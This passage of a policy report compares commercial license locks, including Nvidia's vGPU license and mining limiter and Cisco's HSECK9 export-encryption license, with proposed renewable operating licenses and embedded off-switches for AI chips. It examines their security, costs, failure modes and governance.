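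Nvidia's license check applies only to virtual machines. A company that trains AI models directly on its GPUs, without virtualization, does not need a vGPU license to run them at full speed. The check is in Nvidia's driver, which runs on a machine that the customer controls. Hobbyists have published ways to bypass it and to run the vGPU software on consumer cards it does not support. Most businesses seem to keep paying, probably for the same reasons as HPE's volume customers.

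### Why Nvidia's practice lasted

Resentment at paying twice harmed Nvidia less than Intel, although Nvidia also charges for something the hardware could already do. One reason may be that customers see a software product, since Nvidia provides drivers, updates and a management system along with the right to share a card. Companies that run virtual desktops already buy licenses for the virtualization software and many of the programs on those desktops, often using their own license servers.

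Nvidia's license also covers something customers had set out to buy. A company that wants 200 remote workstations with graphics needs to share its cards from the first day, and it can include the license cost per user in the price of each workstation. Intel, by contrast, asked customers to pay for a possible gain in speed that they would have to work to obtain.

I give most weight to the lack of alternatives. Many design and engineering programs rely on Nvidia's drivers, and rival products for sharing a GPU have never had comparable support, so a customer unhappy with the price has to change more than the card. Intel, by contrast, was losing customers to AMD when it introduced On Demand. This explanation makes for a weak precedent for voluntary acceptance, since it suggests that customers tolerate a lock when they cannot easily leave. It also suggests that a license on AI chips could survive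 commercially, at least while one supplier dominates the market.

### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia had much less success with a restriction on what customers did with their cards. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for video games, it began to sell versions that slowed down when they detected a common kind of mining. Nvidia sold no license to remove the limit, and miners who wanted full speed were supposed to buy a separate line of cards.

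The limit did not hold. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that removed it from one model. Makers of mining software then recovered part of the lost speed, and essentially all of it by 2022. They had a far stronger motive than someone avoiding a console license, because every card could earn money each day it ran at full speed, and a single program served all the miners who owned one. Owners of AI chips would have a similar incentive, with much more money at stake per chip. The contest ended in September 2022, when Ethereum, the currency Nvidia had targeted, stopped using mining.

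## Cisco encryption licenses: a vendor key that enforces export law

The locks described so far mostly serve the vendor's own business, but Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, sells a license called High Security (HSECK9) that also enforces US export rules. Many Cisco routers, the devices that pass traffic between networks, can encrypt data faster than those rules allow for unconditional sale. Cisco therefore ships them with encrypted traffic limited to 250 megabits per second (Mbps), and lifts the limit only after issuing a code for that particular router under this license.

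At 250 Mbps, sending a terabyte takes almost nine hours. That speed is far too slow for a link between two data centers but enough for a small branch office, so many small customers never need the license.

### What the export rule requires

The limit follows from the export rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS lets companies export many encryption products without individual licenses if they meet the conditions of a standing permission called a license exception. The conditions are stricter for network infrastructure, a category that includes routers linking distant sites if their total encrypted throughput is 250 Mbps or more. According to BIS's *License Exception ENC*, exporters of these products must ask BIS to classify them and then report sales twice a year.

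Neither condition requires a manufacturer to build a lock. Cisco seems to have chosen one because it could then sell the same router almost everywhere. According to a Q&A about an earlier router family (Cisco, 2010), the standard license capped each router at 85 Mbps of encrypted traffic in each direction and 225 encrypted connections. With those caps, the router had an unrestricted export classification, and distributors could stock it anywhere except Sudan, Syria, Iran, Cuba and North Korea. The export check applied to the HSECK9 license, which removed both caps.

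The caps applied to American customers too, although they were not exporting anything. Cisco said it had to enforce the limit on every order because it had no direct control over where a router would end up.

BIS also treats software and components that activate encryption in a network infrastructure product as network infrastructure. An HSECK9 license is therefore probably a controlled item itself, and emailing one abroad would be an export, just as shipping a fast router would be.

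*BIS Publishes New Encryption Rule*, a law firm's alert, reports that BIS raised the legal threshold from 90 to 250 Mbps, which explains why Cisco's older cap was 85 Mbps. Even the higher threshold looks dated, since Cisco rates its fastest current secure router at up to 160 Gbps, 640 times the threshold. A vendor can change a software cap when the law changes, but not a limit burned into fuses. Any performance threshold for AI chips would probably need similar revisions.

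HSECK9 also brings in revenue, but how much depends on the router. The British reseller Stone Group's *Cisco U.S. Export Restriction Compliance* page lists the license for several Catalyst 8000 models at £1.10, while LTT Partners' page of the same name lists the version for the older ISR 4000 routers at $1,185.80. Licensing 500 routers would cost £550 at the Catalyst price and $592,900 at the ISR price. Cisco charges for speed on the Catalyst models through separate bandwidth licenses, so their export license serves as little more than a check on the buyer.

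### Most licenses need only a report

Cisco treats the HSECK9 license differently from nearly all its other licenses. *Information About Smart Licensing Using Policy*, Cisco's guide to the licensing system on its routers, sorts licenses into three enforcement types. The table gives the default rules for each.

| Enforcement type | Example | Before use | Reports after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenforced, perpetual | Permanent router software licenses | Nothing | Within 90 days of a change; also a first report within 365 days if the customer bought through a distributor or partner |
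| Unenforced, subscription | Cisco DNA licenses, sold for a fixed term | Nothing | Every 90 days, and within 90 days of a change |
| Enforced | Media Redundancy Protocol, which keeps industrial networks running when a link fails | Authorization code | None |
| Export-controlled | HSECK9 | Authorization code | None |

When a feature's license is unenforced, the customer simply switches the feature on. The router records which licenses it is using, and the customer sends these records to Cisco's online license portal, either automatically or as files. If the records show more use than the customer has paid for, Cisco bills the difference afterward, according to Cisco's *Smart Licensing Using Policy FAQ* (2024). The router displays warnings when the records are overdue, but Cisco designed the system to avoid interrupting the network.

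Cisco makes the reports harder to falsify by putting a credential called a trust code on each device, which the device uses to sign its reports. The trust code is tied to the device's product and serial numbers. This improves on HPE's volume keys, but it still does not cover routers whose owners send no reports.

Cisco lets customers use an ordinary license without checking them first, then expects reports. For an export-controlled license, it checks the customer first, and its default rules then require no further reports about that license. (*Introduction to Smart Licensing*, on Cisco's community site, gives a 90-day reporting rule for export licenses too, so Cisco may have dropped that requirement.) A single advance check suits a rule about who may receive a product, but a government that cared about how the product was used afterward would also need reports.

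### Getting a code

Cisco requires the code for encrypted throughput above 250 Mbps on its ISR 1000 and ISR 4000 routers, the 1100 Terminal Services Gateway, and the Catalyst 8200, 8300 and 8500 platforms. The Catalyst 8000V, a router that runs as software on an ordinary server, needs one when its encrypted and unencrypted traffic together exceed 250 Mbps, a broader requirement than the export rule. HSECK9 also exists for some Catalyst 9000 switches, where Cisco requires a separate key for each chassis that uses a cryptographic feature.

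A customer who orders a fast router usually has nothing to do, because Cisco can install the code at the factory. If the customer adds the license later, the procedure depends on whether the router can reach Cisco. Cisco's *Task Library for Smart Licensing Using Policy* gives the steps for a connected router:

1. The administrator generates a token in the company's account on the license portal and enters it on the router, which receives a trust code in return.
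2. She enters a command that requests an authorization code for HSECK9.
3. The portal issues a code for that router, which installs it automatically.
4. She raises the router's throughput setting above 250 Mbps.

Many Cisco customers, such as armed forces and power companies, keep their networks off the internet. For them the same exchange works with files:

1. The administrator runs a similar command on the router, which writes a request containing its product number, serial number and the license she wants.
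2. She saves the request as a text file and carries it to a computer with internet access.
3. She uploads it to the portal and downloads a file with the authorization code, sometimes after a few minutes' wait.
4. She takes the file back to the router, copies it into flash memory and imports it.

The router doesn't need to contact Cisco again to keep the feature. An administrator with many isolated routers can upload a spreadsheet of their serial numbers and receive all the codes in one file. This routine commercial practice is useful evidence for proposals to license AI chips in data centers that have no outside connection.

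Each code works on one device, like a Dell license file, and a router needs only one code. The security of this scheme depends on how hard it is to change a device's identity. Cisco's newest routers tie their secure startup to a factory-installed device identity, which should be harder to imitate than a Dell service tag. It is unclear whether the license check relies on that identity, and Cisco publishes less than Intel did about how a device verifies its license.

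### Giving a code back

Cisco handles licenses left behind on old machines better than Dell or Lenovo does. Before retiring a router or sending it back for replacement, a customer lowers the throughput setting and disables HSECK9. On most physical models, the customer must also restart the router. The customer then enters a return command, and the router deletes its authorization code and produces a return code. A connected router sends the return code to the portal automatically, while the administrator of an isolated one types it in. The portal then puts the license back into the customer's pool for use on another router.

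Cisco asks for the return code at this point, whereas Dell accepts a promise. A dishonest customer might still try to reinstall a saved copy of the original file, and there is no public information on whether the router would reject it.

The router must also be working, because customers have to run the return command on it. If a router with an older type of license is dead, Cisco tells the customer to open a support case instead. Catalyst 8500 owners must always open a support case, because they cannot disable HSECK9 themselves. Some other models allow a forced return while the license is in use, and the router drops to 250 Mbps.

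### What Cisco relaxed, and what it tightened again

In 2010 Cisco emailed customers a license file for each router. The file worked only with that router's serial number, and Cisco did not allow transfers. Customers who had bought routers before the export caps existed had to buy an HSECK9 license to keep full encryption speed if they upgraded to software that enforced the caps. The license terms allowed Cisco to shut down a feature electronically when its license expired, and made the customer responsible for preparing the network for the shutdown.

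Cisco's next system, Smart Licensing, replaced the files with a pool of licenses in an online account. Administrators had to register each device with Cisco, and devices had an evaluation mode and several possible license states. The current system, Smart Licensing Using Policy, removed the evaluation mode, every license state except "in use", and the registration step for ordinary licenses. *Introduction to Smart Licensing* explains that the single state ends confusion among customers.

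That account comes from Cisco, as does most of the public information about the reaction. It supports the view that the earlier system annoyed customers enough for Cisco to change it, but doesn't show whether they threatened to buy elsewhere, as HP's and Dell's customers did.

In a blog post about the newer system, Cisco wrote that "less than a handful" of licenses still needed advance authorization, and gave HSECK9 as an example of one restricted by trade law. This suggests that a vendor under pressure from customers will loosen its commercial checks before those the law requires. The vendor can also blame the law when customers object to a legally required check.

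Cisco states that its newest routers, the 8000 Series Secure Routers, do not require HSECK9. But the free software tier on these routers still limits encrypted traffic to 250 Mbps unless the customer buys a higher tier. From software version 17.18.1a, the router checks with Cisco and stays at 250 Mbps until it receives an authorized status, which Cisco calls Day-0 Enforcement. In the previous version, a customer could select the paid tier and encrypt at full speed after a restart.

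Cisco has dropped the export key on these routers and brought back advance authorization to make customers pay. The change also affects routers already in use. According to Cisco's upgrade table, a free-tier router that encrypted at full speed under the earlier software is limited to 250 Mbps after the update. HP's customers protested a similar new condition in 2014, but there is little evidence yet of how Cisco's customers have responded.

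Cisco doesn't explain how these routers satisfy the export rule without HSECK9. The 250 Mbps limit may still be how they comply, since it matches the legal threshold. But under the earlier software, nothing on the router stopped a customer from exceeding that limit, so Cisco presumably screened buyers when they ordered. Cisco also offers most of the models with an alternative software image that cannot encrypt customers' traffic, and describes this image as an option for compliance. A version without the sensitive function needs no license check, but it does not serve an eligible customer who wants the function later.

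Owners of isolated networks have less freedom with the new routers. They can still reserve a license offline by exchanging codes, but only with Cisco's approval. The reserved license in Cisco's sample output has start and end dates, so an offline license can be temporary.

### Who decides eligibility

The government writes the categories, and Cisco applies them to individual orders. The 2010 Q&A shows how this worked, although the country lists have since changed.

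| Customer | HSECK9 with a new router | HSECK9 added later |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in 36 favored countries, including the United States | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian customer elsewhere | Yes | Yes, after stating where the router is installed |
| Government or military customer elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Anyone in an embargoed country | No | No |

Cisco's export staff reviewed later orders that needed an export license and rejected those for government or military sites outside the favored countries. These customers could still get the same function by ordering it with the router, which is the difference between the last two columns. Cisco attributed this difference to government inspection rules. A likely explanation is that a router passes through customs with its paperwork, while a license sent by email does not.

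The arrangement costs the government little, since the vendor already knows its customers and processes their orders. But the vendor earns money from each sale it approves, and it relies heavily on what customers declare, so an applicant who gives a false installation site can still get a valid code.

### Resale across a border

Suppose a German company sells a licensed Catalyst 8300 to a dealer, who ships it to a country where the new owner would not qualify for HSECK9. If the company returns the authorization code before selling, the router drops to 250 Mbps. The new owner then has to request a code through their own account, which gives Cisco a second chance to refuse.

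If the company leaves the code in place, the router keeps encrypting at full speed. The code is tied to the serial number, which stays the same, and Cisco's usage reports record licenses but not locations. The customer has to start any of Cisco's return procedures, so Cisco has no evident way to withdraw a code from a router that never contacts it. On Cisco's newest routers, the seller can choose between a factory reset that erases the licensing data and one that keeps it.

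The law covers the second sale. In an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the section *Encryption commodities, software and technology (ENC)* applies the exception to both exports and re-exports but excludes embargoed countries. The dealer may therefore be breaking US law, but the router will not stop him, and BIS would have to find out some other way. Proposals to make AI chips report their location are meant to help detect such resales.

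There is little public evidence of evasion, and no well-documented case of anyone forging an HSECK9 code. Few people would need to forge one, because moving a licensed router to another country requires no technical skill and leaves little trace. A company that Cisco refuses can also legally and easily split its traffic across several capped routers, or run free encryption software on an ordinary server and exceed 250 Mbps without any Cisco equipment. So probably no one has had much reason to break the lock. A buyer barred from the most advanced AI chips would have more reason, because the chips would be much harder to replace.

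## Operating licenses proposed for AI chips

Some researchers have proposed operating licenses for AI chips that would expire unless renewed. A smuggled chip would stop working because nobody renewed its license. By contrast, a Cisco router that has its export code keeps the faster encryption permanently, even if someone later sells it across a border.

Much of the later work builds on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were genuine and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip held its own current license. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The manufacturer or a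 regulator would renew the license periodically, and could refuse if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of export controls or would not take part in a legally required check on how the chip was used.

### The claim of a commercial precedent

Licenses of this kind are "already used in some commercial contexts", according to the paper's summary. It gives no example of a product with such a license, and only compares the license with the keys that unlock paid software. The related technologies it mentions elsewhere do something different. Apple's iPhone refuses unauthorized apps, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many online games rely on a security chip in the player's computer, the Trusted Platform Module, to prevent cheating.

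These examples support the claim that a company can control what runs on a device it has sold and check the device's state remotely. None of them involves a chip that can no longer compute when a permission expires. CNAS (2024) listed the same examples again that December to illustrate the wider class of "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which they fit better.

Intel On Demand is a closer example. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a licensing system already deployed commercially. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, drew the same comparison in January 2024 and considered Intel's product commercially viable. But by the time Ansari repeated that judgment in April 2026, Intel had already left On Demand out of its newer server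 processors.

Intel On Demand is technically similar to the proposed operating licenses. Intel sold signed licenses that its processors check against their own serial numbers, and the processors can meter use. But an On Demand license only adds functions, and a Xeon without one still runs any ordinary program. Nvidia's virtual GPU license, which needs regular renewal, is closer in effect, but a driver enforces it, and only on virtual machines. The CNAS sentence is easy to read as saying that somebody sells a chip that checks a renewable license itself and stops its main work when the license lapses, but neither product does this.

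### Three adversarial settings

How strong the check must be depends on who wants to get around it. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Buyers in a minimally adversarial setting have little desire to cheat, a covert adversary tampers with chips only if it expects nobody to find out, and an open adversary does not care whether anyone finds out. HPE's volume customers, who report their own license counts, would belong in the minimal setting.

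Under the proposal, chipmakers could begin with firmware updates that add an early form of license, as an extra precaution on chips already due for export to places with a high risk of diversion. They would then make chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open or alter them leaves permanent marks. This may be enough where inspectors can examine the hardware periodically. Later generations of chips would be tamper-proof, which would reduce the need for inspections.

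They wrote that current AI chips had some of the necessary parts and that companies could probably close the gaps with moderate effort. Physical security was the difficult part, since commercial designs do not usually defend against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years.

### A license delivered as firmware

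Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, looked for the kind of operating license that a chipmaker could deliver soonest. His design is a form of what RAND and CNAS call offline licensing, in which a chip checks its license without contacting the issuer. A firmware update could add this design to chips already in customers' data centers.

The license is a small file with three entries: the identifier of one chip, a license number, and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file. The chip then follows this procedure:

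1. It starts up, verifies its own firmware, and looks in its permanent memory for an unused license.
2. If it finds none, it reports this, asks for a license and refuses to compute. The owner sends the chip's identifier to the regulator, who decides whether the owner may use the chip and signs a license for it.
3. The chip tests the license it has received.
4. If the license passes, the chip records the license number as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
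5. The chip computes normally while the allowance counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another license.

The test in step 3 has four parts. Write the license content as $m = (d, \ell, a)$, where $d$ is the chip's identifier, $\ell$ the license number and $a$ the allowance, and let $\sigma$ be the regulator's signature. A chip with identifier $d_0$ that has already used licenses up to number $\ell_{\max}$ accepts the license only if

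$$d = d_0, \qquad \ell > \ell_{\max}, \qquad a > 0, \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(m,\sigma) = \text{true}.$$

The first condition stops an owner from using one license on many chips, whereas HPE's customers can use one key on many servers. The second stops the owner from reusing a license on the same chip. The firmware contains the regulator's public key $pk$, so the chipmaker's signature on the firmware protects $pk$ from alteration.

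Petrie's sample license allows $10^{15}$ cycles. On a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second, that lasts

$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.5\times 10^{9}} \approx 667{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little under eight days.

Petrie chose clock cycles because they track how long a chip is in use, every chip can count them, and a chip probably has several clocks whose readings it could compare to detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives, including energy, memory traffic and the arithmetic operations that dominate AI work. These would let a regulator limit particular kinds of computing. Petrie wanted only to switch chips on or off, which made the firmware simpler to write than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, which had to detect mining among many other kinds of program.

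Counting cycles also avoids the need for a calendar clock that the owner cannot set back. But the chip loses any remaining allowance when it is switched off, because preserving the balance would require secure memory that the chip can rewrite often. The license also has no expiry date, so an owner could request more licenses than she needs and save them in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the chip attest that it has used its earlier licenses before the regulator signs new ones.

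He preferred that regulators, not chipmakers, decide who gets a license, because a chipmaker might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Cisco has a similar conflict of interest when it applies export rules to its own sales. Chipmakers could still deliver the approved files from their servers, and the owner of an isolated data center could email a list of identifiers, much as Cisco's customers upload serial numbers.

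### The features the firmware design needs

Petrie's design works only on a chip with firmware verification, rollback protection and permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Management controllers have versions of all three.

| Security feature | Purpose in Petrie's design | Management controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Keeps the owner from loading firmware without the license check | HPE and Dell anchor it in the chip; Supermicro's latest firmware still contained a test key in 2025 |
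| Rollback protection | Keeps the owner from reinstalling firmware that predates the license check or has a known flaw | HPE keeps older packages for downgrades and appears to let owners set the policy |
| Secure permanent memory | Holds the chip's identifier and the number of the last license used | HPE's iLO 7 has a secure enclave; Dell binds licenses to a service tag, which one customer's team entered on a used board |

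The controllers' license enforcement is weak mostly where the vendor wanted to help the owner, by allowing downgrades or letting a technician enter a service tag. An AI chip that enforced a government's license would have to block these actions, or require the owner to go through the manufacturer each time.

Nvidia describes its H100, the leading AI chip when Petrie wrote, as having secure startup, rollback protection and the ability to revoke keys. Petrie inferred that the chip must also have some secure permanent memory, since rollback protection needs it, but could not tell how much was free. He suggested recording used licenses in fuses and guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 bits and one bit per license, weekly licenses would use them up in less than two years. To cover five years, each license would have to run for about 18 days, and a stolen chip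 could keep working for that long. Intel's limit on updates to its processors' license memory would have posed the same problem. Petrie proposed avoiding it by recording nothing. At each start, the chip would generate a request containing random data, and the regulator would sign an answer valid only for that request.

Firmware verification also accepts flawed firmware if the manufacturer has signed it. Petrie warned that one signed release with a flaw in the license check would let every chip that had not moved to a later version run indefinitely. Nvidia made this kind of error when it mistakenly released a driver without the mining limit. Petrie recommended thorough testing, outside reviewers and rewards for reporting flaws. He conceded that an attacker with the right equipment could defeat the firmware physically, but doubted that anyone could do so reliably on thousands of chips.

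He thought a proof of concept would take about three months, a robust version six months, and deployment less than a year. More than two years later, there is no public sign that a chipmaker has adopted the design. Ansari found no working prototype of hardware-enforced licensing in the literature as of April 2026.

### Thousands of switches in place of one

In the firmware design, a single license check prevents an unlicensed owner from using the chip. An attacker might bypass it by glitching, which means briefly disturbing the chip's power supply or aiming a laser at the chip so that it skips the instruction that tests the license. To remove this single point of failure, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed distributing thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across the chip. Each would check for a license independently.

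Each block controls a small piece of essential logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right. The block holds an allowance of operations, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number, which the chip sends through its owner to whoever authorizes the chip's use. The authorizer signs a license valid only for that number. The block verifies the signature and raises its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops its piece of logic, and the chip's results become useless.

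Petrie proposes that a chip switch off when it receives no signal, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that a smuggler has disconnected from the internet and shielded.

The random number has 128 bits, so a block is extremely unlikely to generate the same number twice and accept an old license. The public key is built into the circuit, and the block stores no secret for an attacker to read out. Supermicro's older boards were vulnerable because they stored a shared secret that an attacker could read out.

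Attackers normally need only one success, while defenders must stop every attempt. Petrie argued that the off-switches reverse this, since an attacker must get past nearly all the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The size of the advantage depends on whether she can do this one block at a time. Suppose a glitch fools a block with probability $p$. If a block stays fooled while she works on the next, the expected number of attempts on $N$ blocks is about

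$$\frac{N}{p},$$

which is 10,000 attempts for 1,000 blocks and $p = 0.1$. A machine could make that many. If every failure sends her back to the beginning, the number is at least

$$\frac{1}{p^{N}},$$

which is hopeless. Petrie suggested having the blocks reset their allowance when they detect a glitch and make their checks at random times. The strength of the whole scheme rests heavily on how well those two measures work, and nobody has tested them on a chip of this kind.

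Cutting and rewiring circuits directly would be even harder. The standard tool, a focused beam of gallium ions, is too coarse for the smallest features on current AI chips, and the attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits to each chip.

To guard against an unforeseen flaw, Petrie would mix several kinds of block on the same chip. Some would use secret keys stored in the block instead of public-key signatures, which quantum computers might eventually break. Every block would have its own secret, so extracting one would unlock only that block. But the authorizer would have to keep a copy of every secret. A million chips with 1,000 such blocks each would need a billion keys, which would fit in a file of only about 32 gigabytes that would be extremely valuable to a thief.

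### Cost and maturity

Petrie estimated the cost in silicon from a published design for a small circuit that verifies signatures. It needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the share of an H100's 80 billion transistors is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.5\%.$$

Ansari considers this budget tight. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that a block would also need glitch detectors and circuits that hide its activity from someone measuring power use or radio emissions. The objection is sound for the glitch detectors and for the blocks with secret keys, but weaker for Petrie's main design, because a circuit that checks a signature with a public key has no secret to leak. Even if each block grew fivefold, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5 percent of the transistors. The engineering time is probably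 a greater burden than the extra transistors. Petrie expects that designers could put the blocks in parts of the chip where timing is less tight, but acknowledges that thousands of them could complicate the physical design and that the leading chipmakers would have to do much of the work.

A competing design, *FlexHEG* (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), concentrates enforcement in a separate processor that watches the data entering and leaving the AI chip. The processor sits in an enclosure that erases its secrets or blows fuses if someone breaks in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) set the goal of a design that outsiders could audit and that would be ready to deploy by 2027. FlexHEG could enforce more detailed rules than an off-switch, such as a limit on the size of a training run. But Ansari notes that it reintroduces a single point of failure and that nobody has published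 an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. A fuse blown by mistake would also be permanent, like Dell's processor lock.

The literature of 2025 and 2026 is more cautious about readiness than the proposals of 2024. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop, call research on licensing for AI hardware nascent. They leave open what a chip should meter, how well existing secure startup would protect a license, and how to verify licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale and put off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing at "requires R&D", one step above the lowest rating, "speculative". "Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. The H100's security features, which Petrie hoped to build on, help cloud companies keep their tenants apart, but RAND found that they do not protect the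 chip's operation from physical attack.

Demonstrations so far have addressed related problems. Wired (2024) described one from November 2023, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. The restriction applied only to that model, so the chip would still have run any other software.

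Ansari also cites the CNAS estimate that chips with the new features would need another four years after development to become widespread. With development taking 18 months to four years, the total is five and a half to eight years, so a program that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Fast growth in chip production would help, because new chips would soon outnumber old ones. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for four years, the total would grow about 28-fold, and chips sold before the change would supply less than 4 percent of it.

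### Who would attack, and with what

Researchers now consider attackers far richer than anyone who has tried to avoid a license fee. Petrie designed the off-switches mainly to defend against a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, including the price of the chip. An iDRAC Enterprise license costs about a thousand dollars.

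Ansari groups attackers by their resources. Commercial companies would mostly look for flaws in firmware, and chipmakers can stop them with existing techniques. Well-funded groups outside government could measure a chip's power use or glitch it with equipment they can buy. States could open chips and edit their circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be uneconomical. He worries more that a state would plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. To address this, Petrie proposes auditing the finished design and taking apart and photographing a sample of the manufactured chips.

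CNAS classifies adversaries by how openly they act, which does not always match their resources. A government that has signed a treaty may have the best laboratories in the world and still cheat covertly, because it would lose the treaty if caught. Ansari therefore argues that license hardware need not be unbreakable. It should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and it should leave evidence when a state tampers with its own chips, like the signs of diversion that international nuclear inspectors look for. A standard based on evidence does little about an openly defiant state that already has chips.

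### When a license fails to arrive

When an operating license fails, it stops the machine's main work, whereas a failed feature license removes an administrator's access to the remote console. The thousands of chips in a training run often have to wait for one another, so a few missing licenses could idle them all.

The most obvious cause of a lapsed license is a broken connection to the authorizer. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to find another route, such as satellite or carrying the licenses in on a storage device. In his firmware design, the chip can also store several licenses in advance. Both measures would also let a thief use the chip until its licenses ran out. RAND's version of offline licensing would let an unlicensed chip run at 1 percent of its normal speed, which is enough for an administrator to investigate the fault but too slow to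 make large-scale training worthwhile.

Faults inside the chip are a harder problem. With embedded off-switches, an unlicensed user has to defeat nearly every security block, which also means a lawful user needs nearly every block to work. If one block in a million were defective, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a defective block. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, but replies that chipmakers already manage this risk for the many other ready-made circuits in a chip. They do so partly by testing chips and switching off faulty sections, which may not work for security blocks. If a factory could switch off a faulty security block and keep the logic it controls working, it would have created a way to bypass the off-switch.

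Operating licenses would also be difficult to use in sensitive data centers, because operators would have to let data out. Petrie estimates that a chip's random numbers amount to about 10 kilobytes per request, but admits that owners of isolated networks may suspect that other data is leaving too.

### When someone steals or destroys the signing key

Anyone who obtained the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licenses. This is a realistic risk, because vendors have repeatedly leaked firmware signing keys. Petrie's main defense is to have chips accept a license only if several regulators, or two-thirds of an approved group, have signed it. He would also keep the keys in hardware security modules and use different keys for different batches of chips. The chipmaker's firmware key needs equal protection, because a thief or a rogue employee could use it to release firmware without the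 license check.

The two designs differ in how they could recover if the regulator's private key were stolen. In the firmware version, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an update can replace it, but owners who benefit from the theft won't install the update unless something forces them to. In the embedded version, Petrie deliberately builds the key into the circuit so that nobody can replace it, which means every chip carrying that key would stay unlocked for life after a theft. Giving each batch its own key would limit the loss, but the manufacturer would have to change the pattern it prints the chips from for every batch.

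The number of licenses makes the signing keys harder to protect. Petrie assumes two licenses per block per day. For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the authorizer would sign two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 every second. Computers can do this, but the keys would have to be in constant use on working servers and could not be locked in a vault. Longer licenses or a single signature for a whole chip would reduce the number of signatures but weaken security somewhat.

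Losing the key would be as bad as leaking it. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no chip could renew its license, and all the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, though each backup is another target for theft.

### When a government misuses the switch

Chip buyers abroad have good reason to fear that a foreign government could stop their computers. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement. He rates the technology as needing research but its political prospects as speculative, because it would give a few chip-producing states, currently led by the United States, leverage over everyone else. Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model, but it works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a power station remotely.

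In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the regulator relied on claims from American experts that the chips could report their users' location or stop working on command. CSIS expects that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more they will turn to suppliers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel.

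One of two replies to buyers' concerns is transparency. Aarne, Fist and Withers insist that their mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, and *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes fully open designs that any government could audit. Openness would let buyers confirm that the chip does only what its makers describe, but it would not reassure a buyer who is worried about the license itself, which is already public.

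The second reply is to share control. The interim report would have several countries agree on the rules and update them together through a cryptographic procedure, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see the most distinctive advantages of the technology in international governance. The difficulty is that an operating license stops a chip when approval is missing, so the power to abuse it lies in refusing. If $k$ of $n$ governments must sign each renewal, the number that can shut the chips down by refusing is

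$$n - k + 1.$$

If nine governments share control and two-thirds must sign each license, four could shut the chips down by refusing to sign. If all nine had to sign, as some versions propose, any one of them could. A higher threshold protects better against stolen keys but makes political shutdowns easier. Under a simple majority, a thief would need keys from five governments, and five governments would have to refuse to sign to cause a shutdown. Ansari points out that nobody has yet worked out such an arrangement in detail.

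### Foster's plan for a law

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, has wanted US law to require a license check for some time. Reuters reported earlier that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for "preventing those chips from booting up" without a proper license under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors and which Congress was still considering in November 2026, would provide for tracking chips but not for disabling them.

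In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce a stricter proposal the following year, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site relaying an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The proposal would add requirements that operators of advanced processors hold licenses and that each processor verify its license before connecting.

That last word could allow very different laws. A chip that checks for a license before it starts cannot be used without one, but a chip that checks only before it joins a network could still work by itself. Foster has not yet published a text, so it is also unclear who would issue the licenses, how long they would last, and whether the rule would cover chips already in use. Judging by HP's experience in 2014, the last point would matter most to owners. Petrie had suggested that if the government could not force owners to install new firmware, it could require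 the update for easy approval of their next purchase, or chipmakers could require it for warranty coverage.

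## Nvidia Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

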